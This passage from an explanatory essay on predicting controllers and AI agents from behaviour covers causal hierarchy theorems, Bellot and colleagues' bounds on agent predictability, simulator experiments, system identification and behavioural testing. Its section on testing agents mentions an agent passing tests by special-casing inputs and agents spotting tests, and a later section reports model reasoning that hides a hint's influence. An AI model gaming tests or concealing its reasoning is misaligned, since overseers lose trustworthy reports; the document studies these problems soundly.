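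One evening, with the outdoor temperature steady at 50°F and the heater at 3 kW, the sensor sticks at 64. The outdoor temperature hasn't changed, so the formula still predicts 3 kW and a room at 65°F. A forecaster who knows the controller's rule will predict that the output climbs by half a kilowatt every hour, however hot the room gets, because the reading will always be one degree too low:

| Hours after the sensor sticks | Output predicted from the log | Output predicted from the mechanism | Resulting room temperature |
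|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 kW | 3 kW | 65°F |
| 4 | 3 kW | 5 kW | 75°F |
| 8 | 3 kW | 7 kW | 85°F |
| 14 | 3 kW | 10 kW | 100°F |

After 14 hours the heater reaches its limit and stays there. A room at 100°F is dangerous for a baby or for someone who can't get out of bed. The forecaster who used the log missed this because the formula left out the only quantity the controller responds to.

If the sensor had stuck at 66 instead, the output would have fallen to zero in six hours and the room would have cooled to 50°F. If it had stuck at exactly 65, the heater would have stayed at 3 kW, and the room would have dropped to 35°F on a night when it was 20°F outside. None of these readings is unusual, and each may have appeared in the log many times while the sensor still worked.

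Neither forecaster could have known that the sensor would stick that evening, but the causal model predicts what the heater will do if it sticks, which engineers need to know when they list hazards. A company with thousands of these heaters might have logs from a few stuck sensors, and a forecaster could learn from those without knowing the mechanism. But if all of those sensors had stuck at low readings, the forecaster would have learned to expect overheating, and would probably expect it again when a sensor stuck at 66 and the room went cold.

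## How much does past behaviour reveal about a situation never seen?

A perfect record in the maze left four possible rules, and the demonstrations with the cup and the bowl left infinitely many. These examples don't show how much a record leaves open in general, or whether it can ever exclude an action in a new situation. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem partly answers these questions for causal models of any kind. More recent theorems measure how much remains open when the controller is a competent agent whose goal the observer knows.

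### Seeing, doing and imagining

Questions about causes come in three levels, and the barometer has already illustrated the first two. The first, seeing, covers questions such as how often it rains when the needle is low. The second, doing, covers how often it would rain if someone pushed the needle to low. The third, imagining, covers whether yesterday's rain would still have fallen if someone had held the needle high. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) describe these levels as a hierarchy in which each requires more detailed information than the one below.

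*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) presents the Causal Hierarchy Theorem: for almost any causal model, there is another that gives the same answer to every question at one level of the hierarchy but a different answer to at least one question at the level above. A complete record of observations is therefore almost never enough to answer every question about interventions, and a complete set of experiments is almost never enough to answer every question about what would have happened otherwise.

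"Almost" here means that if someone picked a causal model at random from a smooth distribution over all of them, the chance of picking an exception would be zero, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line with no width. Exceptions still exist. Suppose an experiment shows that a treatment cures everyone who takes it and that nobody recovers without it. Then every patient who took it would have stayed ill without it, so the experiment is enough to answer a question about imagining. If the recovery rates are 99.9% and 0.1%, the answer is no longer certain for each patient, but a doctor who credits the treatment with a treated patient's recovery will still be right at least 99.8% of the time.

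The theorem therefore shows that there is a gap between the levels, but not how wide it is. People can still learn about causes if they know something besides the record. In a randomised trial, for instance, the researchers know that a coin toss decided who got the treatment, which is causal knowledge that the table of results doesn't contain.

### Agents that act on an internal model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how wide the gap is for one kind of controller. Their agent acts as if it had an internal causal model of its surroundings and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model, where utility is a score from 0 to 1. An outside observer can't see the model but has unlimited records of the situations the agent faced, what it did, and what resulted, including the scores.

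An agent is grounded in an environment if its internal model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows from each action there. That is, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the variables, P̂ for the agent's model and P for the real environment. This is a demanding standard, though it may be reasonable to expect an agent to meet it in an environment where it learned by trial and error. Being grounded in one environment does not establish whether the agent's model is right in any other.

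Suppose something in the environment changes, the agent knows about the change, and the observer wants to predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out an action when it is worse than the best alternative under every internal model that fits the records.

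An observer can predict the single action a controller will take if the controller is strongly predictable. Weak predictability only narrows the prediction to a set of possible actions, which does little for safety unless the excluded action is dangerous.

### Two treatments and a blood-pressure drug

The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either high or low, and on unrecorded factors such as fitness. The system is grounded, so its estimates of how well each treatment works among its usual patients are exactly right. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the high level. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

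There are five equally common types of patient, but the records don't show who belongs to which type. The table shows whether each treatment works for each type, first among the usual patients and then with the drug, according to two possible internal models, M and N:

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Usual: treatment 0 | Usual: treatment 1 | Drug, model M: treatment 0 | Drug, model M: treatment 1 | Drug, model N: treatment 0 | Drug, model N: treatment 1 |
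|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | low | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | low | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | high | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | low | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share cured | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

M and N match for every usual patient, so they produce identical records. With the drug, treatment 1 is better than treatment 0 in M (0.8 to 0.2) but worse in N (0.4 to 0.8). A system that uses M will therefore choose treatment 1 for these patients, while a system that uses N will choose treatment 0.

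A forecaster who relied on correlation would probably be confident that the system will choose treatment 1 for people whose blood pressure the drug has made high, because among the usual patients with high blood pressure, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half. That forecast is wrong if the system uses N. If the system uses N and the real world works like M, the system will choose the treatment that cures 20% of these patients over the one that cures 80%, even though it was perfectly accurate about its usual patients.

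M and N are only two of the models that fit. To find the whole range, the observer can split the patients by their usual blood pressure. For the 40% whose pressure was already high, the drug changes nothing, so the records show what would happen to them. Treatment 1 cures them all, and treatment 0 cures half. The other 60% appear in the records only with low pressure, so with the drug each treatment might cure all of them or none. The possible success rates are therefore

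treatment 1: from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

treatment 0: from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The agent's preference gap is the difference between two actions' expected scores in its internal model. The observer can exclude treatment 0 only if the gap in favour of treatment 1 is above zero in every model that fits. The lowest possible value of that gap is treatment 1's worst case minus treatment 0's best case, 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the observer can't exclude treatment 0. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the observer can't exclude treatment 1 either, and the system isn't even weakly predictable.

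The records do narrow things down a little. Without them, either gap could have been as low as −1.

### When a record can exclude an action

The first of the paper's four main theorems on predictability generalises this calculation. An observer can rule out an action if and only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever this test fails to rule out an action, some internal model fits the records and makes that action the best choice. Without further assumptions, therefore, no analysis of the same records can rule out more actions.

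In the simplest case, a share p of the records already has the new condition, whichever action the agent took. Among those records, one action succeeds at rate a and another at rate b. The worst case for the better action is pa, and the best case for the other is pb + (1 − p). The observer can rule out the other action if

a − b > (1 − p)/p

so the lead that the better action needs depends on how common the condition already was:

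| Records that already had the new condition | Lead needed in success rate |
|---|---|
| 50% or fewer | no lead is enough |
| 60% | more than 67 percentage points |
| 80% | more than 25 points |
| 95% | more than about 5 points |

In the medical example p is only 40%, so no success rates could have ruled out either treatment. If a condition never appeared in the records, p is zero, and every action's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The theorem is useful when someone imposes a condition that used to be common, such as giving everyone a blood pressure that most patients already had. It doesn't help with a temperature outside the recorded range or an instruction nobody has given before.

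The full theorem also allows for what the agent sees when it decides, such as the patient's age. Let q be the share of records with both this context and the new condition, m the share without the new condition, and s the success rate within q. An action's expected score then lies between

sq/(q + m) and (sq + m)/(q + m)

Suppose 10% of the records are of people over 70 with high blood pressure, and treatment 1 cured them all. With m at 0.6, its success rate for a patient over 70 who takes the drug could be anything from 0.14 to 1. The range is wide because the theorem allows for models in which changing blood pressure also changes who counts as over 70. An observer who knows the obvious fact that a drug can't change anyone's age can consider the over-70s separately. If half of them already had high blood pressure, the success rate must then be between 0.5 and 1, a range more than two fifths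 narrower.

### Several environments, and changes nobody has described

Records from another environment can help if someone has already imposed part of the new situation there. Suppose the new patients will have a fixed blood pressure and a fixed diet. In the ordinary records, half the patients have that blood pressure and half have that diet, independently of each other, so a quarter have both and the range for each treatment is 0.75 wide. At another clinic that puts everyone on the diet, half the patients match the new situation, so the range is 0.5 wide.

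Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such an environment never makes the bounds worse, provided the agent is grounded there too. The observer can also take the worst case for one action from one clinic and the best case for another action from a different clinic. If some clinic has already imposed the whole new situation, the observer knows the actions' average results from that experiment.

In the opposite case, the system has information that the mechanism determining blood pressure has changed, but nobody has described the new one. Whatever the records contain, the preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, the same range as before the observer saw any records. Some patients might recover only with high pressure and others only with low pressure, and the observer can't tell from the records which are which. The new mechanism might give nearly everyone the pressure that makes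 treatment 1 fail and treatment 0 succeed, or the reverse.

Measurements from the new conditions restore some of what was lost, even if they include no results of treatment. Suppose the system moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure instead of 40%. Nobody knows why the share is higher, but the observer and the system both know the figure. For patients with high pressure, the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least

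1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2)/0.9 ≈ −0.56

where 0.4 is the share of usual patients with high pressure whom treatment 1 cures, and 0.2 is the share with high pressure whom treatment 0 fails. The equivalent figure for treatment 0 is −1, which gives the observer no information. If the new share were 100%, the same formula would give −0.4 and −0.8 again. Below 70% it would give −1 even for treatment 1. Unlike the limits for a known intervention, these are not tight, so the system may be more predictable than they suggest.

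### Judgements of fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether a decision is unfair or harmful according to the agent's own model. One common test of fairness is whether a person would have had a different outcome if they had belonged to another group. This is a counterfactual question, and behaviour reveals nothing useful about the answer. If members of a group have an average outcome of 0.7, then in the agent's model their average outcome as members of the other group could be anything from 0 to 1, so the fairness gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and is always 1 wide, so an observer can't establish from any record that the agent's model treats its decisions as unfair, or as nearly fair. Records are a little more informative about a different test, which compares groups while holding everything else about the person fixed.

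Bellot and colleagues define a decision as harming someone if that person would have been better off under a default alternative. Here the records at least limit how many patients a decision could harm. Treatment 1 cures all the usual patients with high blood pressure, so choosing it over treatment 0 harms none of them. Among the 60% of patients with low blood pressure, each treatment cures a third, and these could be the same people or entirely different people. In the system's model, choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 therefore harms between 0% and 20% of all patients.

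### How much depends on the assumptions

All these limits assume an agent that is fully competent in its usual environment, has a goal the observer knows, and always chooses the best action by its own model. Real systems will fall short of this. The table shows what happens to the medical example when some of the conditions change:

| Condition | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
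|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Probabilities in the agent's model off by up to 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Related goal, which agrees on at least 90% of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Unknown goal | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by sampling models at random and got −0.55 and −0.88. The exact worst cases are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is the share of patients with high pressure whom treatment 1 cures, plus the share whom treatment 0 fails to cure, minus 1. Each share can fall by 0.1, which lowers the gap from −0.4 to −0.6. In the gap in favour of treatment 0, one of the two shares is already zero, so only the other can fall, and the gap drops only to −0.9.

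If the agent doesn't notice small differences in score, an action needs a larger lead before the observer can rule out its rival. For example, if the agent reliably prefers an action only when it is better by more than 0.1, and 80% of the records already have the new condition, the lead needed rises from 25 to 37.5 percentage points.

The goal matters more. In the third row, the system pursues its own notion of health instead of the marker the doctors record. The two agree in at least 90% of the cases where the marker indicates success. Bellot and colleagues present the resulting bounds as wider but possibly still informative. However, the bound for each treatment has the form αP − 1, where α is the rate of agreement and P is the share of patients who have high pressure and recover. This can never be above zero, so it can never exclude a treatment, even if α is 1. The assumption covers only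 recorded successes, so the system might also count every recorded failure as a success. An observer has to limit that possibility too before excluding any treatment.

Observers can't recover both the goal and the internal model from the same records without further assumptions, because many different pairings of the two lead to the same behaviour (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). The medical system might always choose treatment 1 because its model predicts that more patients will recover, or because its model predicts no difference in recovery and treatment 1 is cheaper. Which explanation is true may affect what the system chooses once patients take the second drug.

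Some controllers have no internal causal model. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned one if it adapts well to enough different changes, but a thermostat doesn't adapt at all. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns up the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. Someone who assumed the thermostat would do whatever brought the room closest to its setpoint would have ruled this out.

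The agent also has to know about the change. If nobody tells the medical system about the second drug, it will treat a patient with high blood pressure as it has always treated such patients. Its action is then easy to predict from the records, although the result isn't.

The observer has to know which variables the change affects. The calculation assumed that the drug did nothing to people whose pressure was already high. If it also strains the liver, the observer can no longer tell from the records how even those 40% will respond, and the bounds are too narrow.

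Feedback is a more serious problem for most controllers. The causal models in these theorems have no loops, and Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable for systems in which feedback is important. One can remove the loop by treating each moment's reading and action as separate variables, as Déletang and colleagues did in their equations for an agent with memory. But then a new condition that lasts 50 steps counts as familiar only if it held at all 50 steps of a recorded run. A condition that holds at each step with a probability of 90%, independently of the other steps, lasts 50 steps in about 0.5% of runs, far below the 50% needed to exclude anything.

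Real records are also limited, and with 100 patients on each treatment, sampling error alone could put the estimate of −0.4 anywhere between about −0.52 and −0.28. Levine lists a related open problem, which is how many experiments an observer needs to recover an agent's causal model to a given accuracy if each experiment reveals only one action.

The bounds may also seem too cautious, because a bizarre internal model counts as much as a plausible one in setting them. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation. They contrast their approach with work by Yoshua Bengio and others, which gives each candidate model a probability based on the data and uses these to estimate the probability of harm. An observer who does this can make a forecast even where the bounds exclude nothing, but the forecast depends partly on how plausible the observer found each model before seeing the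 data. The records can't change the relative probability of M and N, since both models fit them equally well, so an observer who starts out thinking M twice as likely as N will still think so after a million patients.

An observer could also ask a language model what it would do in the new situation. The theorems don't account for this kind of evidence, and Bellot and colleagues doubt that a system's answers will always match its actions. Knowing a rule that constrains the system can help more. For example, an observer who knows that training or a software filter reliably prevents the system from choosing treatment 0 can rule out that choice without any records.

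Knowledge of causal structure also tightens the bounds. Bellot and colleagues show that they become strictly narrower if the observer has measured a factor that accounts for all the confounding between blood pressure and recovery, and that factor also accounts for all of it in the system's model. In the extreme case there is no confounding, so patients whose pressure the drug has raised respond like those whose pressure was already high. Treatment 1 then cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half, a gap of exactly 0.5, so the observer can predict that the system will choose treatment 1. With the assumption of no confounding, the records that excluded nothing before are enough to predict the choice, but only if the assumption is true of the system's model. It is false in N, and an observer who made it about a system that uses N would confidently predict the wrong treatment.

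## How can an outsider gain causal knowledge of a controller?

Assuming no confounding made the medical system's choice predictable, but nobody could have learned from the system's records whether that assumption was true. An outsider has to get this kind of causal knowledge by changing the controller's surroundings, changing something inside the controller, or asking it for an explanation and checking the answer.

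### Experiments in a simulator

Déletang and colleagues describe a procedure for an analyst who has a trained agent and a simulator but can't read the agent's internals. The analyst first puts the agent in a few test environments and interferes with them to see what seems to matter. Next, the analyst picks a handful of variables, such as the type of floor and the agent's final position, and writes a causal model of which ones could affect which. The analyst estimates the model's probabilities from simulated runs, including some in which the analyst forces an event that would never occur by itself. The analyst can then use the model to predict what an intervention would do, and check the prediction with new runs. The analyst can also rewind a simulated run to a chosen moment, change one thing, and compare the two outcomes.

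The grass-and-sand maze was the simplest use of this procedure. In another maze, the floor at the start of a wide corridor showed where the reward was: on the left for grass and on the right for sand. The agents could see only one tile around them, so the floor was out of sight by the time they had to turn. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none. In some runs, the researchers let the agent take three steps and then pushed it to the opposite wall:

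| | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ends on the left after grass, undisturbed | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Ends on the right after sand, undisturbed | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Ends on the left after grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Ends on the right after sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent without memory had been walking along the wall on the reward's side, so its position stored the information it needed, and the push erased that information. In undisturbed runs, the floor and the agent's position matched about 99% of the time, so an observer couldn't tell which one the agent was using. People bump into robots in corridors, so a hospital buying a delivery robot would want to know whether the robot relies on its position in this way.

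Experiments can also show what a controller needs in order to succeed. One agent had to reach a reward behind a door, and it usually fetched a key if the door was closed. When the researchers prevented it from picking up the key, its success rate fell to about 50%, presumably because the door was closed in about half the runs. Its success rates without this intervention didn't reveal that it needed the key, because it got the reward in 97.4% of the runs in which it picked up the key and 98.9% of those in which it didn't.

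One experiment may not settle a causal question. In a corridor with a red and a blue agent, the leader chooses a direction and the other agent copies it at the same moment, with occasional random moves. Watching them leaves the probability that blue is the leader at 0.5, however long the record. If the analyst forces red to go left and blue goes right, that probability rises to 0.82. If blue also goes left, the probability falls only to 0.36, because a leader would have gone left half the time anyway. If blue follows red in ten such experiments in a row, the probability drops below 0.01.

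Questions about what would have happened otherwise are harder, unless the analyst can rewind the same run. In another of the DeepMind examples, an agent goes through an open gate on the right and picks a red pill over a green one. Would it have picked red if the left gate had been open instead? Without a simulator of that agent, the analyst needs to know what kinds of agent it might be. Déletang and colleagues assumed that it either liked red or liked green, with equal probability, and trained one agent of each kind for comparison. After seeing it pick red, they were 99.6% sure that it liked red. An agent of either kind picks its favourite 99.6% of the time, so the probability of red behind the other gate is

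0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992

This answer depends heavily on there being only two kinds of agent. Suppose instead that a third of agents like red, a third like green, and a third pick red on the right and green on the left. Seeing the agent pick red on the right then rules out only the agents that like green, and the probability of red behind the left gate is about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues accept that such claims are meaningful only with a suitable population for comparison.

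### Pushing to see what pushes back

An outsider can look for what a controller is keeping steady by trying to change it. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979, in BYTE magazine) calls this the test for the controlled variable. The outsider picks a quantity, works out how far a push should move it if nothing is controlling it, and pushes. If the quantity moves about as far as expected, the outsider tries another. If it moves much less, the outsider looks for what is opposing the push, then finds the sensor that detects the quantity and blocks it. The test succeeds if the resistance then disappears.

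His imaginary example is a statue that barely tilts when someone pushes it. An iron rod behind it would explain this without a controller. But if the statue's base tilts to counter each push, a controller is probably at work. The outsider finds a photocell nearby and covers it. The statue still resists and the floodlights come on, so the photocell belongs to a different system. After the outsider disconnects four strain gauges in the base, the statue tilts when pushed.

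In his experiment with a real person, three cursors drifted across a screen, each with its own hidden disturbance, and one handle moved all three:

C1 = D1 + H

C2 = D2 − H

C3 = D3 + H

The person chose a cursor and used the handle to hold it still for about a minute against a disturbance they couldn't see. Typically, the handle's position (H) had a correlation of about 0.1 with that cursor's position (C) and a correlation of 0.995 in absolute value with the disturbance (D). Kennaway's simulated loop had the same pattern.

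Comparing actual movement with expected movement identifies the right cursor even though the correlations are misleading. Suppose each disturbance wanders independently with a standard deviation of 10, and the person is holding the second cursor still. The handle has to follow D2, so its standard deviation is also 10. An uncontrolled cursor should then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The first and third cursors do, but the second hardly moves.

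People are bad at working out what a controller is controlling if they only watch it. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a 32-second video of two pens on a whiteboard, joined by rubber bands with a knot in the middle. One person moved a pen around, while the other had been told to keep the knot over a dot. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked out the instruction. Many thought the second person was drawing something, such as a pair of boxing kangaroos. In an online study, 13% of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before got it right. Asking people to watch the knot didn't help much. Five out of 40 succeeded, compared with four out of 39 who were asked to watch the pen.

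Willett and colleagues also wrote a program whose only goal was to keep the knot near a target position. Its pen movements had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones. The fit was best with the target slightly to one side of the dot, which they attribute to the person seeing the board at an angle. The goal is therefore enough to produce the drawing, but a program that mirrored the other pen would have produced nearly the same one. A third person could distinguish the two by tugging at the knot directly, because only someone who was controlling the knot would respond.

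The outsider can test only the quantities they think of. Powers notes that even his three cursors offer an unlimited number, because a person could also keep two cursors level or make one swing back and forth in a rhythm. The outsider has to choose pushes that distinguish between these possibilities. For example, when the outsider pushes the first cursor by 10 units, the handle stays still if the person is holding the second cursor still, but moves by 5 if the person is keeping the two level.

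### Injecting a signal into a closed loop

A forecaster who knows a controller's rule also needs to know how the plant responds to it. Control engineers estimate this response from measurements, a process called system identification, but feedback makes it difficult. In the lecture slides *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, Enqvist explains that feedback makes the plant's input depend on earlier disturbances, so several methods that work well in an open loop give wrong answers in a closed one.

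The simplified car from the beginning shows how wrong they can be. Its speed was y = 10u − 5w, where u is the throttle angle and w the gradient, and the cruise control set u = 10(r − y). Suppose an engineer doesn't know the first equation and tries to learn it from a log of throttle and speed at a fixed target. Each extra 1% of gradient lowers the speed by 5/101 mph and opens the throttle by 50/101 of a degree. The best straight line through the log therefore has a slope of −0.1 instead of the true +10, and the engineer concludes that opening the throttle slows the car down.

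The general formula, ignoring delays, shows where the −0.1 comes from. Write the plant as y = gu + v and the controller as u = s − fy, where v is the disturbance and s is a signal from outside the loop. If s and v are independent and have variances S and V, the slope of the line is

(gS − fV) / (S + f²V)

With no disturbance, this equals g, the right answer. With no variation in the outside signal, it equals −1/f, which depends only on the controller. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the same result for loops with delays, where the estimate of the plant approaches minus the inverse of the controller as the disturbances grow relative to the outside signal. The log contains the controller's rule, since in this example throttle plotted against speed gives an exact line with a slope of −10. But the speed changes by only a twentieth of a mile per hour for each 1% of gradient, so an ordinary speedometer's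 errors would hide that line.

The remedy is to add a known signal c to the throttle that has nothing to do with the hills. Solving the equations again gives

y = (100r + 10c − 5w) / 101

u = (10r + c + 50w) / 101

The engineer now ignores the correlation between throttle and speed and compares how strongly each correlates with the injected signal, c. One degree of signal raises the speed by 10/101 mph and the throttle by 1/101 of a degree. The ratio is 10 mph per degree, which is the throttle's true effect on speed. Statisticians call c an instrumental variable. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal this way for systems with delays and feedback.

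The better the controller works, the more readings the experiment needs. The cruise control cancels 99% of the injected signal, and a hill moves the throttle much more than the remaining 1% does. If the road's gradient varies by about 1% and the signal by about 10 degrees, the engineer needs roughly 10,000 independent readings to estimate the slope to within 1 mph per degree, or roughly a million if the signal varies by only about 1 degree.

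Engineers can sometimes leave the outside signal out of the calculation if they model the disturbances accurately. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) provides 10,000 measurements from a closed loop whose true equations the students can look up. One standard method finds a nonexistent peak in the plant's response and assigns it a low uncertainty. A model with the right equations for the plant but none for the disturbances is also badly wrong. Adding suitable equations for the disturbances brings the model very close to the truth. The data still have to vary enough, and Enqvist recommends varying the target as one way to ensure this.

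*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that, for nonlinear plants, fitting a model from the outside signal makes the bias much smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

An experiment can also miss a real cause because of where it starts. Baumann and colleagues compare pairs of runs that are the same except for one quantity, and give the example of a system in which

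x₁(next) = x₁ × x₂

If x₁ starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever x₂ is, so an engineer who tries only that starting point will wrongly conclude that x₂ has no effect. They recommend using a rough model, even one with false links, to find starting points where the two runs should differ most. They also prefer many short runs to one long run, since the effect of the starting point may fade.

### Testing how an AI agent succeeds

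Many tests of AI agents record only whether the agent completed a task. Cherep and colleagues argue that testers should also examine the agent's sequence of actions and change its surroundings to find out what it responds to. They describe two agents that fix a bug in a program, one by writing special cases for the inputs in the program's tests and the other by correcting the underlying fault. Both pass every test, but the first will fail on inputs that the tests don't include. A reviewer could distinguish the two agents by reading their edits or by running each repaired program on new inputs.

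They define the problem using a score M and a property of interest φ, such as the agent's strategy. The score fails to identify the property if two agents, A and B, have M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B). A behavioural test is an extra measurement that differs whenever φ differs. No finite set of tests will separate every pair of agents that differ somewhere, so in practice a tester has to settle for separating the strategies that seem plausible.

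An outsider can gain causal knowledge of a controller by changing its context. For example, a shopping agent might recommend whatever has the highest rating or work out what the customer wants, and the customer may buy the product either way. A tester can show the agent two versions of the same web page that differ only in the ratings. Suppose the agent recommends a certain kettle on 80% of pages where the kettle has the higher rating and 30% of pages where it has the lower one. If the tester assigned the ratings at random, the ratings caused the difference of 50 percentage points. Cherep and colleagues built software that alters web pages before they reach an agent, and report that leading agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges.

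A lack of variation can also be informative. A customer-service agent that offers an immediate refund may get the same satisfaction ratings as one that investigates. If a tester makes the complaints more complicated and the agent's conversations don't get longer, the agent is probably following a script. A tester who has found a script can easily predict that customers who learn about the refunds will start to invent complaints.

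Agents may also behave differently in groups, so tests of one agent at a time can miss some behaviour. Cherep and colleagues suggest testing whether a cautious agent takes more risks when it competes with others. Most of their proposals are still plans for research. An agent that recognises an altered page as a test could also make the experiment's results misleading.

### Changing a network from inside

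An outsider with access to a neural network can change the numbers it computes between input and output. One common method starts with two inputs, such as a maze with the pill on the left and the same maze with the pill on the right. The researcher saves the numbers that one component produces for the first maze, then runs the network on the second maze with the saved numbers in place of the component's own. If the agent now turns left instead of right, that component carries information about the pill's position that affects the turn.

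In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues used interventions like this on a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identifies eleven channels, or groups of numbers, that tracked the cheese's position. By changing them, they could partly control where the agent went. Changing the channels is a more specific test than moving the cheese, because it shows which part of the network the information passes through.

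The control was only partial because the network stored the goal's position redundantly in several places. Redundancy can hide a cause completely. If either of two components is enough to make a car brake, switching off just one has no effect. A researcher who tests them one at a time may therefore conclude that neither matters.

Knowing how a network handles familiar inputs doesn't guarantee a good forecast for unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), by Dan Friedman and colleagues, compares trained networks with simplified versions of the kind researchers use to understand them. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on data like the training data, but less well on data that differed from it systematically. Cherep and colleagues say more generally that this kind of research can support strong claims about causes inside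 a system, but that it is difficult to turn these claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other environments. They suggest using behavioural tests to find a pattern and internal interventions to find out what produces it.

### Asking the system for an explanation

Anyone who can query a language model can ask it to explain its answers. One way to test whether an explanation is useful is to see if it helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. In a 2023 paper, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation was misleading, even though the answer about eagles was correct. Chen and colleagues found that the explanations from the models they tested were often a poor guide to the models' other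 answers, and that more convincing explanations were no more accurate.

Newer models do better on this measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Harry Mayne and colleagues, tested 18 models on about 7,000 changed questions. Other language models predicted each model's answers, with and without its explanations. A predictor that is right 70% of the time without an explanation and 76% with one has gained 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations helped, but most of the errors remained. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were seriously misleading.

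Explanations can also omit the real cause. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Someone who read the reasoning in the other cases would not have predicted that changing the hint would change the answer. The researchers discovered the hint's effect by adding and removing it, which is an experiment on the input. An outsider can therefore get ideas about causes from an explanation, but still needs to test them.

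### What the experiments cost

For all these methods, someone has to decide which variables to examine, and Déletang and colleagues consider this the main difficulty. It was easy to guess that the floor mattered in a maze with two kinds of floor. But a driving system's camera image contains millions of numbers, and the feature the system relies on may not have a name.

Even after someone has chosen the variables, there may be too many combinations to test. A tester can instead divide the range of values into a few regions and test each one. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to find rewards in the southern part of a room, then tested it with rewards in each part of the room. It succeeded 99% of the time in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. Testing four regions was enough to show that the agent's success depended on where the reward was, and a tester could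 then divide the worst regions further.

A tester can also vary all the conditions at once. If the tester sets twenty yes-or-no conditions at random in each of 400 runs, each condition will be on in about 200 runs and off in the rest. The tester can then estimate each condition's average effect on the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, without trying all million combinations. But if the controller does something dangerous only when ten particular conditions are all on, the 400 runs will miss it about two times out of three.

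Most experiments that would be dangerous in the real world have to be run in a simulator, and the results apply to the real controller only if the simulator includes everything that matters. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX did not meet this condition, because its engineers intervened on the stabilizer but not on the sensor, where the fault began in both accidents.

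## Can good prediction do without causal knowledge?

Experiments on a controller take time and money, and a forecaster may not need them. The forecaster could instead give a statistical model every available measurement, whether or not it is a cause of the outcome, and see how well the model predicts in new conditions. The largest test of this idea used records about people rather than machines, but it also required models to learn under one set of conditions and predict under another.

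### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared the two approaches on 16 tasks, such as predicting whether someone has diabetes or is unemployed. Each dataset covers several domains, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in another. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups. They consulted published research to sort the features (the columns of each table) by their relation to the outcome:

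| Group | Relation to the outcome | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | almost certainly influences it, with little influence in return | education, past smoking, sex |
| Arguably causal | may influence it, or influence may run both ways | obesity, diet, exercise |
| Anti-causal | the outcome influences the feature | high blood pressure, heart disease |

After training 42,000 models, they found that models with every feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. Models with the arguably causal features (which included the causal ones) came next, and models with only the causal features came last. The causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in a new domain than the models with every feature did in seven tasks. They lost less in just one task, about deaths in hospital, and only because they predicted the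 most common outcome for everyone.

The researchers may have put some features in the wrong group, so to check, they removed or added one feature at a time and also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these beat the full set. The exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where models did better in the new domain without the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is plainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly, so the exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

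Programs that search data for causes did no better. One named causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

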